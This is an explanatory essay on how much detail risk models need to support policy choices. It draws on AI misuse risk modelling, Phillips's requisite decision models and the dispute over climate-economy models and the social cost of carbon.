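# How Detailed AI Risk Models Should Be to Support Policy Choices

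## Risk models, capability models and what detail means

Governments and companies increasingly rely on models to make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI), including models of the harm it might cause and of how fast its abilities will grow. A model here is a simplified description of a process, usually numerical, that an analyst can use to work out consequences. Models range from a single multiplication to computer simulations with hundreds of inputs, and specialists disagree on how detailed they should be.

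Suppose an official must decide whether to require a safeguard that stops AI systems from helping criminals write malicious software. One analyst makes a one-line estimate that a hundred criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, one attempt in fifty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $1 million, for a total of $20 million a year. The safeguard would cost $2 million a year, and the analyst thinks it would prevent half the damage, so the official should require it. (These figures are invented.) A second analyst offers a simulation with a hundred inputs. Whether the simulation is worth having depends on what the extra detail consists of and whether any of it could change the decision.

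### What the models describe and what they are for

A risk model is a structured account of how a source of danger leads to harm, usually with estimates of likelihood and severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which lays out the chain of events from the danger to the harm, and risk estimation, which estimates how likely that chain is and how severe the harm would be.

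A capability model measures or forecasts what AI systems can do but does not estimate harm. The simplest example is a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Touzet and colleagues treat such scores as inputs to a risk model. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They describe capabilities as sources of risk, and say that whether harm follows also depends on who has the system, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. For example, if the groups able to exploit software flaws already had as many as they could use, an AI system could double its score at finding flaws without causing more damage.

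Estimating risk from capability therefore requires an extra part in the model. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), experts supply that part. They imagine that a given benchmark task is the hardest one an AI system can solve, then estimate how likely a criminal group with that system would be to complete a particular step of an attack. The link between score and risk is therefore a judgement, even if the score is precise.

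Officials and companies use these models to set thresholds, which are levels of computing power, capability or risk that trigger a required action when a system crosses them. For example, Murray and colleagues recount that the US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours. Models also help officials and companies choose safeguards, decide whether to allow a release, and prepare for crises.

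These choices require different kinds of risk model. For crisis planning, a rough model may be enough. The UK's National Risk Register places dangers from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood against impact, and a ministry can use the grid to decide what to rehearse without following each disaster step by step. Comparing safeguards requires a model of those steps. Jackson and colleagues argue that a threshold question calls for a model that is clear around the threshold, whereas choosing the best safeguard calls for an accurate picture of the causal path. A release decision needs a model that covers the range of possible misuse, because a system on the market is open to every kind at once.

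### Four kinds of detail

A complaint that a model is too simple or too complicated is hard to assess without knowing what kind of detail the critic means. The critic may mean granularity, the usual word for how finely a model divides a process into steps. For example, a model could treat "breaks into a company's network and extorts money" as one step or twenty.

Detail may mean the number of parameters, which are the numbers a model needs as input. More steps usually mean more parameters, but the number of parameters can also grow without added steps. Murray and colleagues ask their experts about most parameters at roughly five levels of AI capability, so a model with twenty parameters needs about a hundred estimates.

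Modellers also have to decide whether to include links between parameters. For example, a skilled group does well at every stage of an attack, and an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. A modeller who leaves out such a link assumes that the two parameters vary independently.

Models also differ in breadth, the range of scenarios they cover. Murray and colleagues combined standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack, which gave 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone, and chose a small set to model. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe noted that models of a few selected scenarios tend to give a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound is good enough for comparing safeguards, but it is poor evidence that a system is safe. Breadth and granularity also draw on the same limited resources, so a team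 that models one attack in forty steps has probably left out many others.

In practice the four tend to grow together. *Mind the hubris* (Puy and Saltelli, 2022), an essay on the drive towards ever larger models in the environmental sciences and epidemiology, gives the example of a model of pollution in an aquifer. The model's builders might extend it to show how the pollution reaches the surface, how crops take it up, and how it affects people's health. Each extension adds parameters, and some doubt about how to join them to the rest of the model.

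### Working with uncertain numbers and uncertain structure

That last doubt is an example of structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which factors and links a model should contain, rather than about the values of its numbers. Touzet and colleagues separate the error that comes from a limited sample, which more data can reduce, from the error that comes from the form of the model. If an analyst fits a straight line to a curved relationship, more data will not remove the mismatch. The official's $20 million has this second kind of problem if AI draws new groups into crime, and a better count of today's groups would not fix it.

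Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see which of them change its output or the decision. An input can change the output without changing the decision. If each successful attack cost $2 million instead of $1 million, the estimate of damage would double, but the official would still require the safeguard. The benefit would fall to the cost if the damage estimate were five times too high, or if the safeguard prevented a tenth of the damage instead of half. A sensitivity analysis like this takes little work and often helps an analyst decide what to study next, but it can only test inputs that are already in the model.

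Monte Carlo simulation replaces single input values with ranges. A computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the output is given those ranges, so poor ranges make the spread unreliable. Unless the modeller has linked the inputs, the computer draws each one independently.

A Bayesian network is one way to include the links. It consists of a diagram with arrows showing which variables depend on which, and a table for each variable giving its probability for every combination of values of the variables it depends on. Analysts can use new evidence about one variable, such as a test result, to update the probabilities of the others. The tables grow quickly as the number of dependencies increases. A yes-or-no variable that depends on three other yes-or-no variables needs 8 probabilities, and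 one that depends on ten needs 1,024.

There is seldom enough data on new dangers to fill in such tables, so analysts use expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical judgements from experts. In the version that Murray and colleagues use, experts estimate alone, discuss their answers and revise them, and the analysts then combine the revised figures. Each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within the range. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills, and each added parameter adds to that work.

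### The arithmetic of adding parts

The number of possible links grows faster than the number of parameters. With n parameters there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 parameters give 10 pairs and 10 give 45. The second analyst's hundred inputs give 4,950 pairs, too many correlations for a panel of experts to estimate. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume parameters are independent, and they consider this assumption rarely justified.

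Parameters can also interact in groups larger than pairs. Puy and Saltelli count every group of two or more parameters that might jointly affect the result in a way that none of them does alone. A model with k parameters has 2^k − k − 1 such groups, which is 26 for five parameters and 1,013 for ten. Most of these interactions will be negligible in any given model, but the analyst can find out which ones matter only by running the model many times, and large simulations are often too slow for that.

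The links matter because they affect how errors accumulate. Suppose the first analyst knows each of the four factors in the single line (groups, attempts, success rate, cost) to within a factor of 2, so the true value might be half or double the estimate. Because the factors multiply, we can count errors in doublings. If all four errors move together, the total may be off by four doublings, a factor of 16. If they are independent, they partly cancel because some will be too high and others too low. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, here √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 doublings, or a factor of 4.

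If the errors are independent, the $20 million estimate has a range of $5 million to $80 million. At the bottom of that range the safeguard prevents $2.5 million of damage and still pays for itself. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the range widens to between $1.25 million and $320 million, and at the bottom the safeguard prevents only about $0.6 million and no longer pays for itself. For intermediate cases, let r be the correlation between any two of the errors. The square of the total error, measured in doublings, is then 4 + 12r, which is the sum of 1 for each of the four factors and 2r for each of the six pairs. A correlation of 0.5 gives a total error of a factor of about 9. A correlation of only 0.12 is enough for the safeguard to stop paying for itself at the bottom of the range.

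Shared errors of that size can easily arise, because an expert who overrates AI will probably overrate it at every step. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this in their simulation by drawing all the numbers from one expert at a time, so that an expert's overestimates stay together.

Puy and Saltelli conclude that more detailed models often give more uncertain results. This is a weaker objection to detail than it sounds, because the builder of a simple model has fixed each omitted factor at some value without mentioning it. The wider range from the larger model may therefore reflect the uncertainty more accurately. Detail does harm when nobody explores that range, because the output then looks far more exact than it is, as Puy and Saltelli also warn.

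### What the parts are good for

Decomposition means splitting a quantity into parts, estimating each part and combining the estimates. Suppose an analyst can guess a total only to within a factor of 10. By the arithmetic above, splitting it into four parts helps if the analyst knows each part to within a factor of about 3.2 and the errors are independent. If the errors move together, the analyst must know each part to within a factor of about 1.8.

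Experiments support the idea that the value of splitting an estimate into parts depends on the parts. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people ten questions with known answers. Some people estimated the answer directly, while others estimated components that the researchers then combined. For the yearly number of car accidents in the United States, direct estimates were typically off by a factor of 93 and decomposed ones by a factor of 1.9. For the yearly number of Argentine immigrants, decomposition raised the typical error from a factor of about 5 to about 47, because people were as unsure of the components as of the total and their errors did not cancel. Across the ten questions, decomposition mostly improved estimates of very large numbers that people knew little about and mostly worsened estimates of smaller ones.

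All of these were quantities that someone could look up. There is little evidence on whether breaking a question into parts helps people estimate the probability of an unprecedented attack. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, looked for studies showing that multiplying the probabilities of separate conditions improves yes-or-no forecasts, and found hardly any relevant ones. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who warn that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the extra judgements tire people out.

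Splitting a step into components can also lose information. An expert who estimates whether a hostile state will get into a network draws on a general sense of how often states succeed, by any route. Once the modeller lists particular routes, the model treats any route missing from the list as impossible. Murray and colleagues therefore leave a step whole when choosing its components would introduce more error than judging the step as a whole. They find this is typical when there are records of how often a step succeeds but not of how.

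Splitting the estimate is still useful, for a reason that has little to do with accuracy. The official's safeguard acts on one part of an attack, the writing of malicious software, and the first analyst's "one attempt in fifty" combines this with everything else. The claim that the safeguard would prevent half the damage therefore had to come from outside the model. Suppose instead that a group gets into a network one time in five, has working software half the time, and escapes detection long enough to collect its money one time in five. The product is still one in fifty. If the safeguard cuts the chance of having working software from 50% to 25%, it saves $10 million a year. If most groups can get their software elsewhere, that chance may fall only to 45%, and the saving is $2 million, which equals the safeguard's cost.

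So the official needs to know how easily criminals can find a substitute. The single line gave no reason to ask this, and dividing the break-in into ten smaller steps would not help answer it. The decision analyst Lawrence Phillips called a model "requisite" when its form and content are just sufficient to settle a particular problem, and three steps may be enough for this one.

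## A company's product decision and the theory of requisite models

Phillips's idea came out of a consulting job. A medium-sized British manufacturer had a best-selling product that brought in 70% of its revenue and had nearly killed a user. The managing director feared that the government might ban it and wanted to replace it with a safer design. He took versions of the new design to his board eleven times in eleven months, and the board rejected them all. The directors had some reason to hesitate, because the new product, though an improvement, was conventional and might lose market share to rivals that used microchips, as Phillips explains in *Requisite decision modelling* (1982).

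### The board's decision

Phillips interviewed the sales, finance and production managers and drew a decision tree, a diagram that forks at each choice and each uncertain event. Every branch of an event has a probability, and every path ends in a value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its paths, each multiplied by the path's probability. The options were to keep the old product or introduce the new one. The uncertain events were when the rival technology would arrive, when the firm's own new technology would be ready, and how well the new product would sell. Three attributes described the consequences over ten years.

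When the managing director saw a draft of the tree, he remembered that an earlier product launch had gone badly, so Phillips added a fork for a clear or a troubled launch of the new product. The finished tree had 20 paths for the new product and 30 for the old one.

In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* (2025), Phillips puts the expected value of the new product at £81.6 million and that of the old one at £77.2 million. He thinks the small gap explains why the board had been stuck. Several directors disputed the probabilities and the financial values, so the group tried out their figures on a portable computer during the meeting. The directors made the assumptions more and more pessimistic, but the old product came out ahead only when three of these changes were combined, and no director believed all three. The board approved the new product at that meeting, although its members still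 disagreed about the numbers.

The fork that the managing director had asked for mattered most. The new product was worth £88.8 million with a clear launch, which had a 60% chance of happening. These figures imply a value of about £70.8 million after a troubled launch, which is less than the old product was worth. The new product was the better choice only if the chance of a clear launch was above about 36%.

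The managing director asked whether he could justify spending up to £11.6 million, the difference between £88.8 million and £77.2 million, to guarantee a clear launch. Phillips said yes, and describes this as calculating the value of better information. The figure seems too high. The firm was going to choose the new product anyway, valued at £81.6 million, so guaranteeing a clear launch would add only £7.2 million. Finding out in advance how the launch would go, without being able to control it, would be worth about £2.6 million, because the firm could keep the old product in the 40% of cases where trouble lay ahead. The managing director thought he could get close to a sure launch for less than half of the £11.6 million, and he hired a design consultant.

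Comparing two sales forecasts might have led to the same choice of product. However, the directors could not have used that comparison to test their separate objections, and it would have left out the launch problem. But the tree included only two options, so it could not show whether a third would have been better, such as withdrawing the old product until the firm's own new technology was ready.

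### How a group builds a requisite model

*A theory of requisite decision models* (1984) turned this experience into a general procedure. A specialist builds the model together with the people who own the problem. Phillips defined the owners as everyone responsible for some aspect of the decision (1982, quoted in Humphreys and Wisudha, *Techniques and Tools Providing Strategic Decision Support*, 1990). The group starts with a rough model and looks at the result, which usually makes someone uneasy. Either the model lacks something that person knows, or the person's intuition needs correcting. The group works out which, revises the model and looks again. Sensitivity analysis speeds this up by showing which disagreements affect the result. When the analysis produces no new intuitions about the problem, the model is requisite and the work stops.

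Nobody decides in advance how detailed the model will be. Unease can also lead a group to discard the structure it started with. A chapter by Phillips in Humphreys and Wisudha's volume describes a shampoo company whose head office thought it spent too much on advertising. The managers compared six strategies on a list of costs and benefits, and several still looked tenable after many changes to the scores. They realised that their real problem was how to divide money between advertising, promotion and distribution. The next morning they built a new model with 60 combinations of spending levels. They finally cut the advertising agencies' budgets by 10% and doubled the promotion budget, a decision they would not have reached by adding detail to the first model.

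Phillips writes that at every stage such a model represents the "social reality" of the owners' shared understanding of the problem, rather than the outside world. For example, nobody had measured the 60% chance of a clear launch. It was the figure the managers were prepared to work with. A model can therefore accurately record what a group thinks and still be wrong about the market. Phillips accepts this. In a later passage, which Wood (2004) quotes in *A study of the perception of the impact of modeling*, he calls a requisite model "conditionally prescriptive" at best, meaning that it supports an action provided that the group accepts what went into it.

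This makes validation awkward, since there is no single fact to compare the model with. Phillips (1984) proposes checking it against a second requisite model, built for validation, which would have several criteria and could draw on both scientific and clinical disciplines. The idea seems to be to judge a decision model on several grounds at once, much as one judges a treatment. But someone must also decide when the validation model is good enough, so the same difficulty applies to it. The proposal does not require anyone to compare the original model's probabilities with what later happened.

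The 2025 restatement relies even less on calculation. Phillips now also takes it as a sign that a model is requisite when the accountable decision maker no longer feels uneasy about what to do. He drew this from his experience with Robb Wilmot, then head of the computer company ICL, who had £200 million to invest in alternatives to mainframes. Wilmot tried one assumption after another, then suddenly told Phillips to close the computer because he knew what to do. Phillips never learned what he decided. He now describes a requisite model as a "transitional object", which helps people contain their anxiety while they try out possible futures and which they may discard afterwards.

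Phillips also insists that the specialist should work with the client rather than hand over an answer. One British company had paid consultants to interview its staff, model on their own whether to build a new factory, and recommend a decision. The company told Phillips that the consultants had not tackled the underlying problem. Its managers then built a model with him and chose to refurbish an existing factory. This matters for AI policy because specialists often build risk models without much involvement from the officials who will use them.

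### A test for when to stop

Phillips gives no formula for how much detail is enough, but the board's last exercise suggests one. An analyst can calculate how much an input must change before the choice changes, then ask whether anyone thinks the estimate could be that far off.

Suppose a safeguard on AI systems costs $50 million a year and halves the yearly chance, p, of a $10 billion loss. (These figures are invented.) The expected yearly saving is $5 billion times p. This equals the cost when p is 1%, so the safeguard is worth buying if p is higher.

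If experts can say only that p lies between 3% and 20%, the saving is between $150 million and $1 billion a year. Even this very rough estimate settles the choice. If the range is 0.2% to 5%, the saving is between $10 million and $250 million, and the choice is open. A more detailed model might then be worth having, provided it could move the whole range to one side of 1%. Narrowing the range to between 2% and 5% would settle the choice, but narrowing it to between 0.5% and 3% would leave the official no better able to choose, even though it would improve understanding of the risk.

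Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines as the amount by which a signal would reduce the expected loss if the decision maker made the best use of it. Learning where p lies between 3% and 20% has zero value because it would not change the choice.

For the wider range, we need to know how likely the different values of p are. Suppose there is a one in four chance that p is 5% and a three in four chance that it is 0.2%. Buying the safeguard gains $200 million a year in the first case and loses $40 million in the second, an average gain of $20 million, so the official should buy it. A study that revealed p would have a three in four chance of saving her $40 million a year, so it is worth $30 million a year. Other probabilities give different values, up to about $33 million for this range. The value of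 such a study is the most the official should pay for detail about p, and real studies are worth less because they never reveal p exactly.

The ceiling assumes that she decides by averages. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds that when decision makers have only a range of probabilities, the value of information depends on the rule they use to choose. An official who plans for the worst value in the range would look only at p = 5%. At that value, the expected yearly cost is $300 million with the safeguard and $500 million without it, so she buys the safeguard. By her standard, the study has no value in advance, because its worst possible result is 5% and she has already planned for that. Two officials with the same range could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to pay for a more detailed model.

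Varying p alone is too weak a test, because the other inputs are uncertain too. Suppose the official starts with a p of 10%, a loss of $10 billion, and a safeguard that removes half the risk. Following the board's method, the official would add pessimistic assumptions about the safeguard's value until the choice switches. These might be that p is really 3%, the loss is $5 billion, and the safeguard removes only a quarter of the risk. The safeguard is still worth buying under any two of these changes, but all three together reduce the saving to $37.5 million, and the official should not buy it. If nobody believes all three, Phillips would stop modelling at that point.

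### How a group can be at ease and wrong

That last step is weaker than it looks. Phillips says that in the company's case three directors each disagreed with several of the probabilities. Suppose each had challenged the part he knew best, and each was right. Together, their corrections would have made the old product the better choice, but every director would still have voted for the new one because each accepted only his own correction. The fact that nobody believes the whole combination is therefore poor evidence that it is unlikely, since it only shows how beliefs are spread among the directors. The problem should be worse for AI risk, where one person may know about attackers, another about the systems and a third about the defences. An analyst can partly deal with it by estimating how likely the combination is, using the judgement of whoever knows most about each input.

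A group's confidence can also be misplaced. In 2009 the European Medicines Agency had to decide whether to approve vaccines against H1N1 influenza in September or wait a month for fuller trial data. Phillips worked on a decision tree with 24 scenarios, which gave 216,500 expected deaths and serious illnesses for September approval and 291,547 for October. Waiting would have been justified only if the chance of a moderate pandemic was above 84%, and nobody at the first meeting thought it was that high. The agency approved the vaccines in September, and the pandemic turned out milder than that of 1918. That does not make the decision a mistake, given what people knew at the time, but the group's comfort with the answer did not test its judgement of how likely a moderate pandemic was.

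Another weakness of the stopping rule is that a group can run out of new intuitions because its members are tired, frightened or too alike. Humphreys and Wisudha's volume reports on 47 decision conferences, the intensive meetings at which such groups build their models. Groups under threat built models with fewer options and criteria than groups that faced opportunities. The sample was not representative, and the researchers offer the finding only as a working hypothesis. If it holds, groups will stop adding to their models soonest when the danger seems greatest, which is roughly the opposite of what one would want for AI.

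Sensitivity analysis does not help with options that nobody mentions. Wood cites this objection from de Reuck, Schmidenberg and Klass, who also complain that the method ignores differences in power among the participants. A junior manager may well keep quiet about an alternative that the managing director dislikes.

Wood's own research was on public bodies in Britain. She found that the central claim for these meetings, that modelling leads to shared understanding and commitment, had no empirical support when she began. Her interviews and survey showed that the connection was more complicated, and that how far participants came to share an understanding depended partly on whether they could follow the modelling. This is a reason to keep models small, separate from any concern about errors in the numbers, because owners who cannot follow a model cannot use their unease to correct it.

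### Decisions with many owners

The manufacturer had one board and one managing director who had to answer for the result, which public decisions rarely have. The best test of Phillips's approach in public policy is probably the work of Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM), which the government set up in 2003 after years of stalemate. Experts scored nine ways of storing or disposing of the waste on 26 criteria. Members of the public, local governments, campaigners and others then gave their own weights to the criteria. Phillips reports that deep disposal came out ahead with every group's weights, and stayed ahead when the committee used pessimistic scores for it and optimistic ones for its rival. All nine members of the committee agreed for the first time. One of them, a former chair of Greenpeace UK who had always opposed deep disposal, explained that all the other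 options were worse.

The switching test succeeded here. The groups did not have to agree on what mattered most, because their disagreement did not affect the ranking. The government accepted the recommendation in 2006. But it then had to find a community willing to take the waste, which different people had to decide, and CoRWM (2025) still lists the choice of a site as a recurring issue in its work programme.

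The committee's critics wanted quite different improvements. A House of Lords report, *Radioactive Waste Management*, called it essential to give CoRWM more technical expertise of its own. Dietz and Morton (2011), in *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks*, compared CoRWM with the Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change. They concluded that CoRWM would have handled uncertainty better with explicit probabilities, and that the Stern Review needed more public involvement.

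Phillips's 1984 theory holds that a requisite model is more likely to be adequate if the owners hold a variety of views and use the adversarial process well, and if the specialist provides a neutral perspective and setting.

The advice about varied views is the part that applies best to AI policy. Most people who might suffer from a cyberattack will not be in the meeting, but they don't need to be if the analysts publish the switching point, the probability at which the decision would change. Anyone who reads that the switching point for the vaccine decision was 84% can check whether their own estimate would reverse it, which is hard to do with a model that only its builders can run.

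Neutrality is harder to secure. In interviews with 40 people who lived near a hazardous waste incinerator, Humphreys and Wisudha's colleagues varied how the interviewer introduced the subject. People explored few issues when given a vague prompt or a fully worked-out problem, and many when given a set of scenarios. The researchers concluded that no interviewer can be impartial, because every question frames the problem in some way. A facilitator who arrives with a ready-made diagram of an AI attack has already chosen most of what the group will discuss. Having two facilitators start from different diagrams would be more realistic than looking for a neutral one.

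People have tried the adversarial process on AI risk, with discouraging results. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes a forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put it at 0.38%. Long discussion did little to bring the groups closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up in which 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed worked on the question together. That effort took months and also produced little convergence, according to *Why They Disagree* (2025).

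On Phillips's view, this is less of a failure than it sounds, because the two sides need to agree only on what to do. A gap between 0.38% and 3% matters for a policy that becomes worthwhile at 1%, but not for one that becomes worthwhile at 0.1% or 10%.

*Why They Disagree* traces the disagreement about AI risk to different causal models, different forecasts and different ideas of intelligence and control. The directors could put all their doubts into one tree, but people who disagree about which causes belong in the tree cannot, and one side would stay uneasy however often the group changed the numbers. An official facing this disagreement would do better to run the switching test separately in a simple model from each side. If both models favour the safeguard, she can adopt it without settling the argument. If they do not, adding steps to either model is unlikely to help, and she should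 look for evidence on the point where the two models differ.

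## Climate-economy models and the social cost of carbon

Climate economists have had a dispute like this since 2007, and the source of their disagreement is easy to find. The Stern Review implied that each tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) does more than $200 of harm, enough to justify immediate, drastic emissions cuts. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, put the harm at about $20 or less and recommended starting with modest cuts. Both used integrated assessment models (IAMs), which combine models of the climate and the world economy. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, argues that each would have reached the other's conclusion with the other's inputs.

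The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the harm from emitting one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. A government can use it to set a carbon tax or to judge a regulation. A rule that cuts emissions at a cost of $30 a tonne is worth having if the social cost of carbon is above $30.

### How DICE gets from emissions to a price

Nordhaus built the first version of his model, DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), around 1990. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) describes the 2023 version. It treats the world as one economy with a single product. Population, capital and productivity determine output, and each $1,000 of output initially releases about 0.29 tonnes of industrial CO2. A few equations then calculate how much of the CO2 stays in the air and how much heat it traps. Each doubling of the CO2 concentration eventually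 warms the planet by 3°C. Warming reduces output, and the model repeats the calculation for the next five years.

Cutting emissions also reduces output. In 2020 the cost, as a share of output, is 0.109 × μ^2.6, where μ is the fraction of emissions cut. Halving emissions costs about 1.8% of output, and eliminating them costs about 11%. A computer searches for the path of cuts that gives people the highest total welfare over time. To find the social cost of carbon, the analyst adds a small amount of CO2 in one year, calculates how much consumption falls in later years, and converts those losses into today's money.

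The link from warming to lost output is called the damage function. In DICE-2023 it is

share of output lost = 0.003467 × T²,

where T is the warming in degrees Celsius since 1765. At 3°C the loss is 0.003467 × 9, or 3.12% of output. At 6°C it is 0.003467 × 36, or 12.5%.

Of the 3.12%, 1.62 points come from published studies of damage and 1 point comes from a study of climate tipping points. The remaining 0.5 points are what Barrage and Nordhaus call a judgmental adjustment, for harms that nobody has yet measured reliably. They also caution that they fitted the equation to warming of between 1 and 4°C.

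### What a distant loss is worth today

Most of the damage from a tonne emitted now lies decades or centuries ahead, so the result depends heavily on how the analyst compares future money with present money. The usual formula is

present value = future loss ÷ (1 + r)^t,

where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years. Suppose climate change causes $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. At a rate of 1.5% we divide by 1.015^100, which is about 4.43, and the damage is worth about $226 billion today. At 4.5% we divide by about 81.6, and it is worth about $12 billion. Three percentage points change the answer by a factor of 18.

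Economists often calculate the discount rate with the formula r = δ + ηg. Here δ is the rate at which we discount people's welfare merely because they live later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 2, an extra dollar counts a quarter as much for someone with twice the consumption. Stern set δ near zero on ethical grounds and η at 1, so with growth of 2% his rate is about 2%. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% and η at 2 to match what investors earn in markets, which gives 5.5% at the same growth rate.

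Barrage and Nordhaus ran DICE-2023 at several fixed discount rates. For a tonne emitted in 2020, the social cost of carbon is $33 at 5%, $87 at 3%, $170 at 2% and $429 at 1%. Better climate science would not settle which rate to use. Pindyck treats δ, the rate of time preference, as a policy choice, and says economists can offer little beyond their personal views on whether it is wrong to give future people less weight.

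### Pindyck's case against the models

Pindyck, an economist at MIT, has made the best-known attack on climate-economy models, calling them "close to useless" for policy analysis. He objects partly because modellers can get almost any result by choosing the inputs, especially the discount rate. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) goes further and says that a model is hardly needed, since choosing a discount rate more or less determines the social cost of carbon.

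That is an exaggeration. In 2009 the US National Research Council published a small grid of estimates, which Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, reproduce:

| Discount rate | Relatively low damage | Higher damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $10 | $100 |
| 3.0% | $3 | $30 |
| 4.5% | $1 | $10 |

Moving from the highest discount rate to the lowest multiplies the figure by ten, and so does moving from low damage to higher damage. The effect of the rate is smaller than the factor of 18 above because some of the damage occurs in less than 100 years. Someone who has chosen a discount rate therefore still has to judge how bad warming will be.

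Pindyck's criticism of the damage function is more serious. He says that modellers make it up, since no theory gives its shape and no data exist on what happens to an economy in the decades after 5°C of warming. Modellers choose coefficients that give losses of a few percent for moderate warming, in line with common opinion. Nordhaus had supported his earlier coefficients with a figure that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, had taken from a survey of several IAMs. *Valuing Potential Climate Impacts* (Diaz and Moore, 2017) likewise describes the usual functional form as simple "if arbitrary", and notes that modellers tend to fit it to estimates at a single level of warming, such as 2 or 3°C.

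An estimate of the loss at one level of warming does not determine the loss at other levels. Suppose damage rises with the cube of warming instead of the square, and we choose the coefficient so that the loss at 3°C is still 3.12%. The loss at 6°C is then 25% instead of 12.5%.

Warming might slow economic growth instead of removing a share of each year's output, and Pindyck cites statistical studies of more than a hundred countries that suggest it does. Cutting yearly growth from 2% to 1.9% leaves output more than 9% lower after a century. No choice of coefficient in the DICE equation would reproduce this effect, because the loss in that equation depends only on current warming.

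Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2, is another difficulty. It depends on feedbacks, such as the effect of warming on clouds. In a simple model that Pindyck borrows from the climate scientists Roe and Baker, sensitivity equals λ₀ ÷ (1 − f), where λ₀ is the warming without feedbacks and f is their combined strength. If λ₀ is 1.2°C, sensitivity is 3°C when f is 0.6, 4°C when f is 0.7, and 6°C when f is 0.8. A small error in f changes the estimate more the closer f is to 1. Pindyck concludes that even the published ranges, which put about a 5% chance on a sensitivity above 7°C, probably understate the uncertainty.

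He argues that unless the discount rate is very low, the most likely course of warming would do too little damage, in present value, to justify strict policy. The case for strict policy then depends on a small chance of catastrophe, and there is no evidence to support the damage function's estimates for catastrophes.

Pindyck objects to modellers who would handle uncertain parameters with a Monte Carlo simulation, arguing that nobody knows the right probability distributions for those parameters either. He took three plausible distributions for future warming, gave them the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid that warming. The simulation also keeps the modeller's equation, so drawing the coefficient on T² ten thousand times does not test whether the exponent should be 3. In a later passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's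 *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), he recommends a simple sensitivity analysis on key parameters as more informative and more transparent.

Pindyck is right about what a simulation can do with a single equation. A modeller can also assign weights to several equations and sample among them, so that the result at least reflects uncertainty about the exponent. But the weights would be opinions, and Pindyck could fairly ask why anyone should hide them inside a simulation.

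### The simpler alternative and what it assumes

Pindyck proposes estimating the social cost of carbon from a few catastrophic outcomes. Experts would list these outcomes and agree on plausible probabilities for them. In his example, if the world takes no action, in 50 years there is a 20% chance of a 10% fall in output, a 10% chance of a 30% fall and a 5% chance of a 50% fall. The experts would then estimate how much the world would have to cut emissions to remove those outcomes. Dividing the present value of avoiding them by the total cut in tonnes gives a rough social cost of carbon.

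His example stops before the final figure, but some invented numbers can complete it. The expected fall in output is 2% + 3% + 2.5%, or 7.5%. If world output would otherwise be $200 trillion a year, and the fall lasts ten years, the expected loss is about $150 trillion. Discounted over 50 years at 3%, that is about $34 trillion. If avoiding this loss requires cutting emissions by a trillion tonnes, the social cost of carbon is about $34 a tonne.

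Anyone can check this calculation and change the inputs they disagree with. Doubling the chance of the worst outcome raises the figure to $46. But the result still depends on the discount rate, and is $91 at 1% and $13 at 5%. It also depends on how long the disaster lasts, which Pindyck's example does not specify. If output stayed down for twenty years instead of ten, the figures would rise by roughly 60% to 90%.

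The method also assumes that experts can agree on the probability of events that have never happened. Pindyck expects this to be easier than agreeing on the details of an IAM. He compares it to Cold War estimates of the chance of nuclear war, which also rested on judgement but which he thinks were useful for assessing arms control. This comparison supports making such estimates, but it does not show that they were accurate. The method also leaves out ordinary damage from moderate warming. It gives an average benefit per tonne, whereas setting a tax or regulation requires an estimate of the harm from one more tonne. The two could differ a good deal if the risk of disaster rises steeply as CO2 builds up.

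### Replies from the modellers

Nordhaus (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, accepts that damage is the hardest part of the problem. He argues that modellers have to calibrate, or set parameters from outside evidence, when they lack the data to estimate the whole system. Climate modellers and engineers do the same. He also tested uncertainty about five inputs to DICE, including the damage function, and found that the average social cost of carbon was only about 15% above his best guess. That is reassuring about the coefficients, but it does not address Pindyck's complaint about the equations, because the test varied only the parameters.

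According to Metcalf and Stock's summary, *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (Weyant, 2017) offers another reply. It argues that the wide range of results reflects gaps in scientific and economic knowledge more than flaws in the models, and that modellers should report the range better. It is hard to disagree with this, but Pindyck objects to what officials do with a number once they have it.

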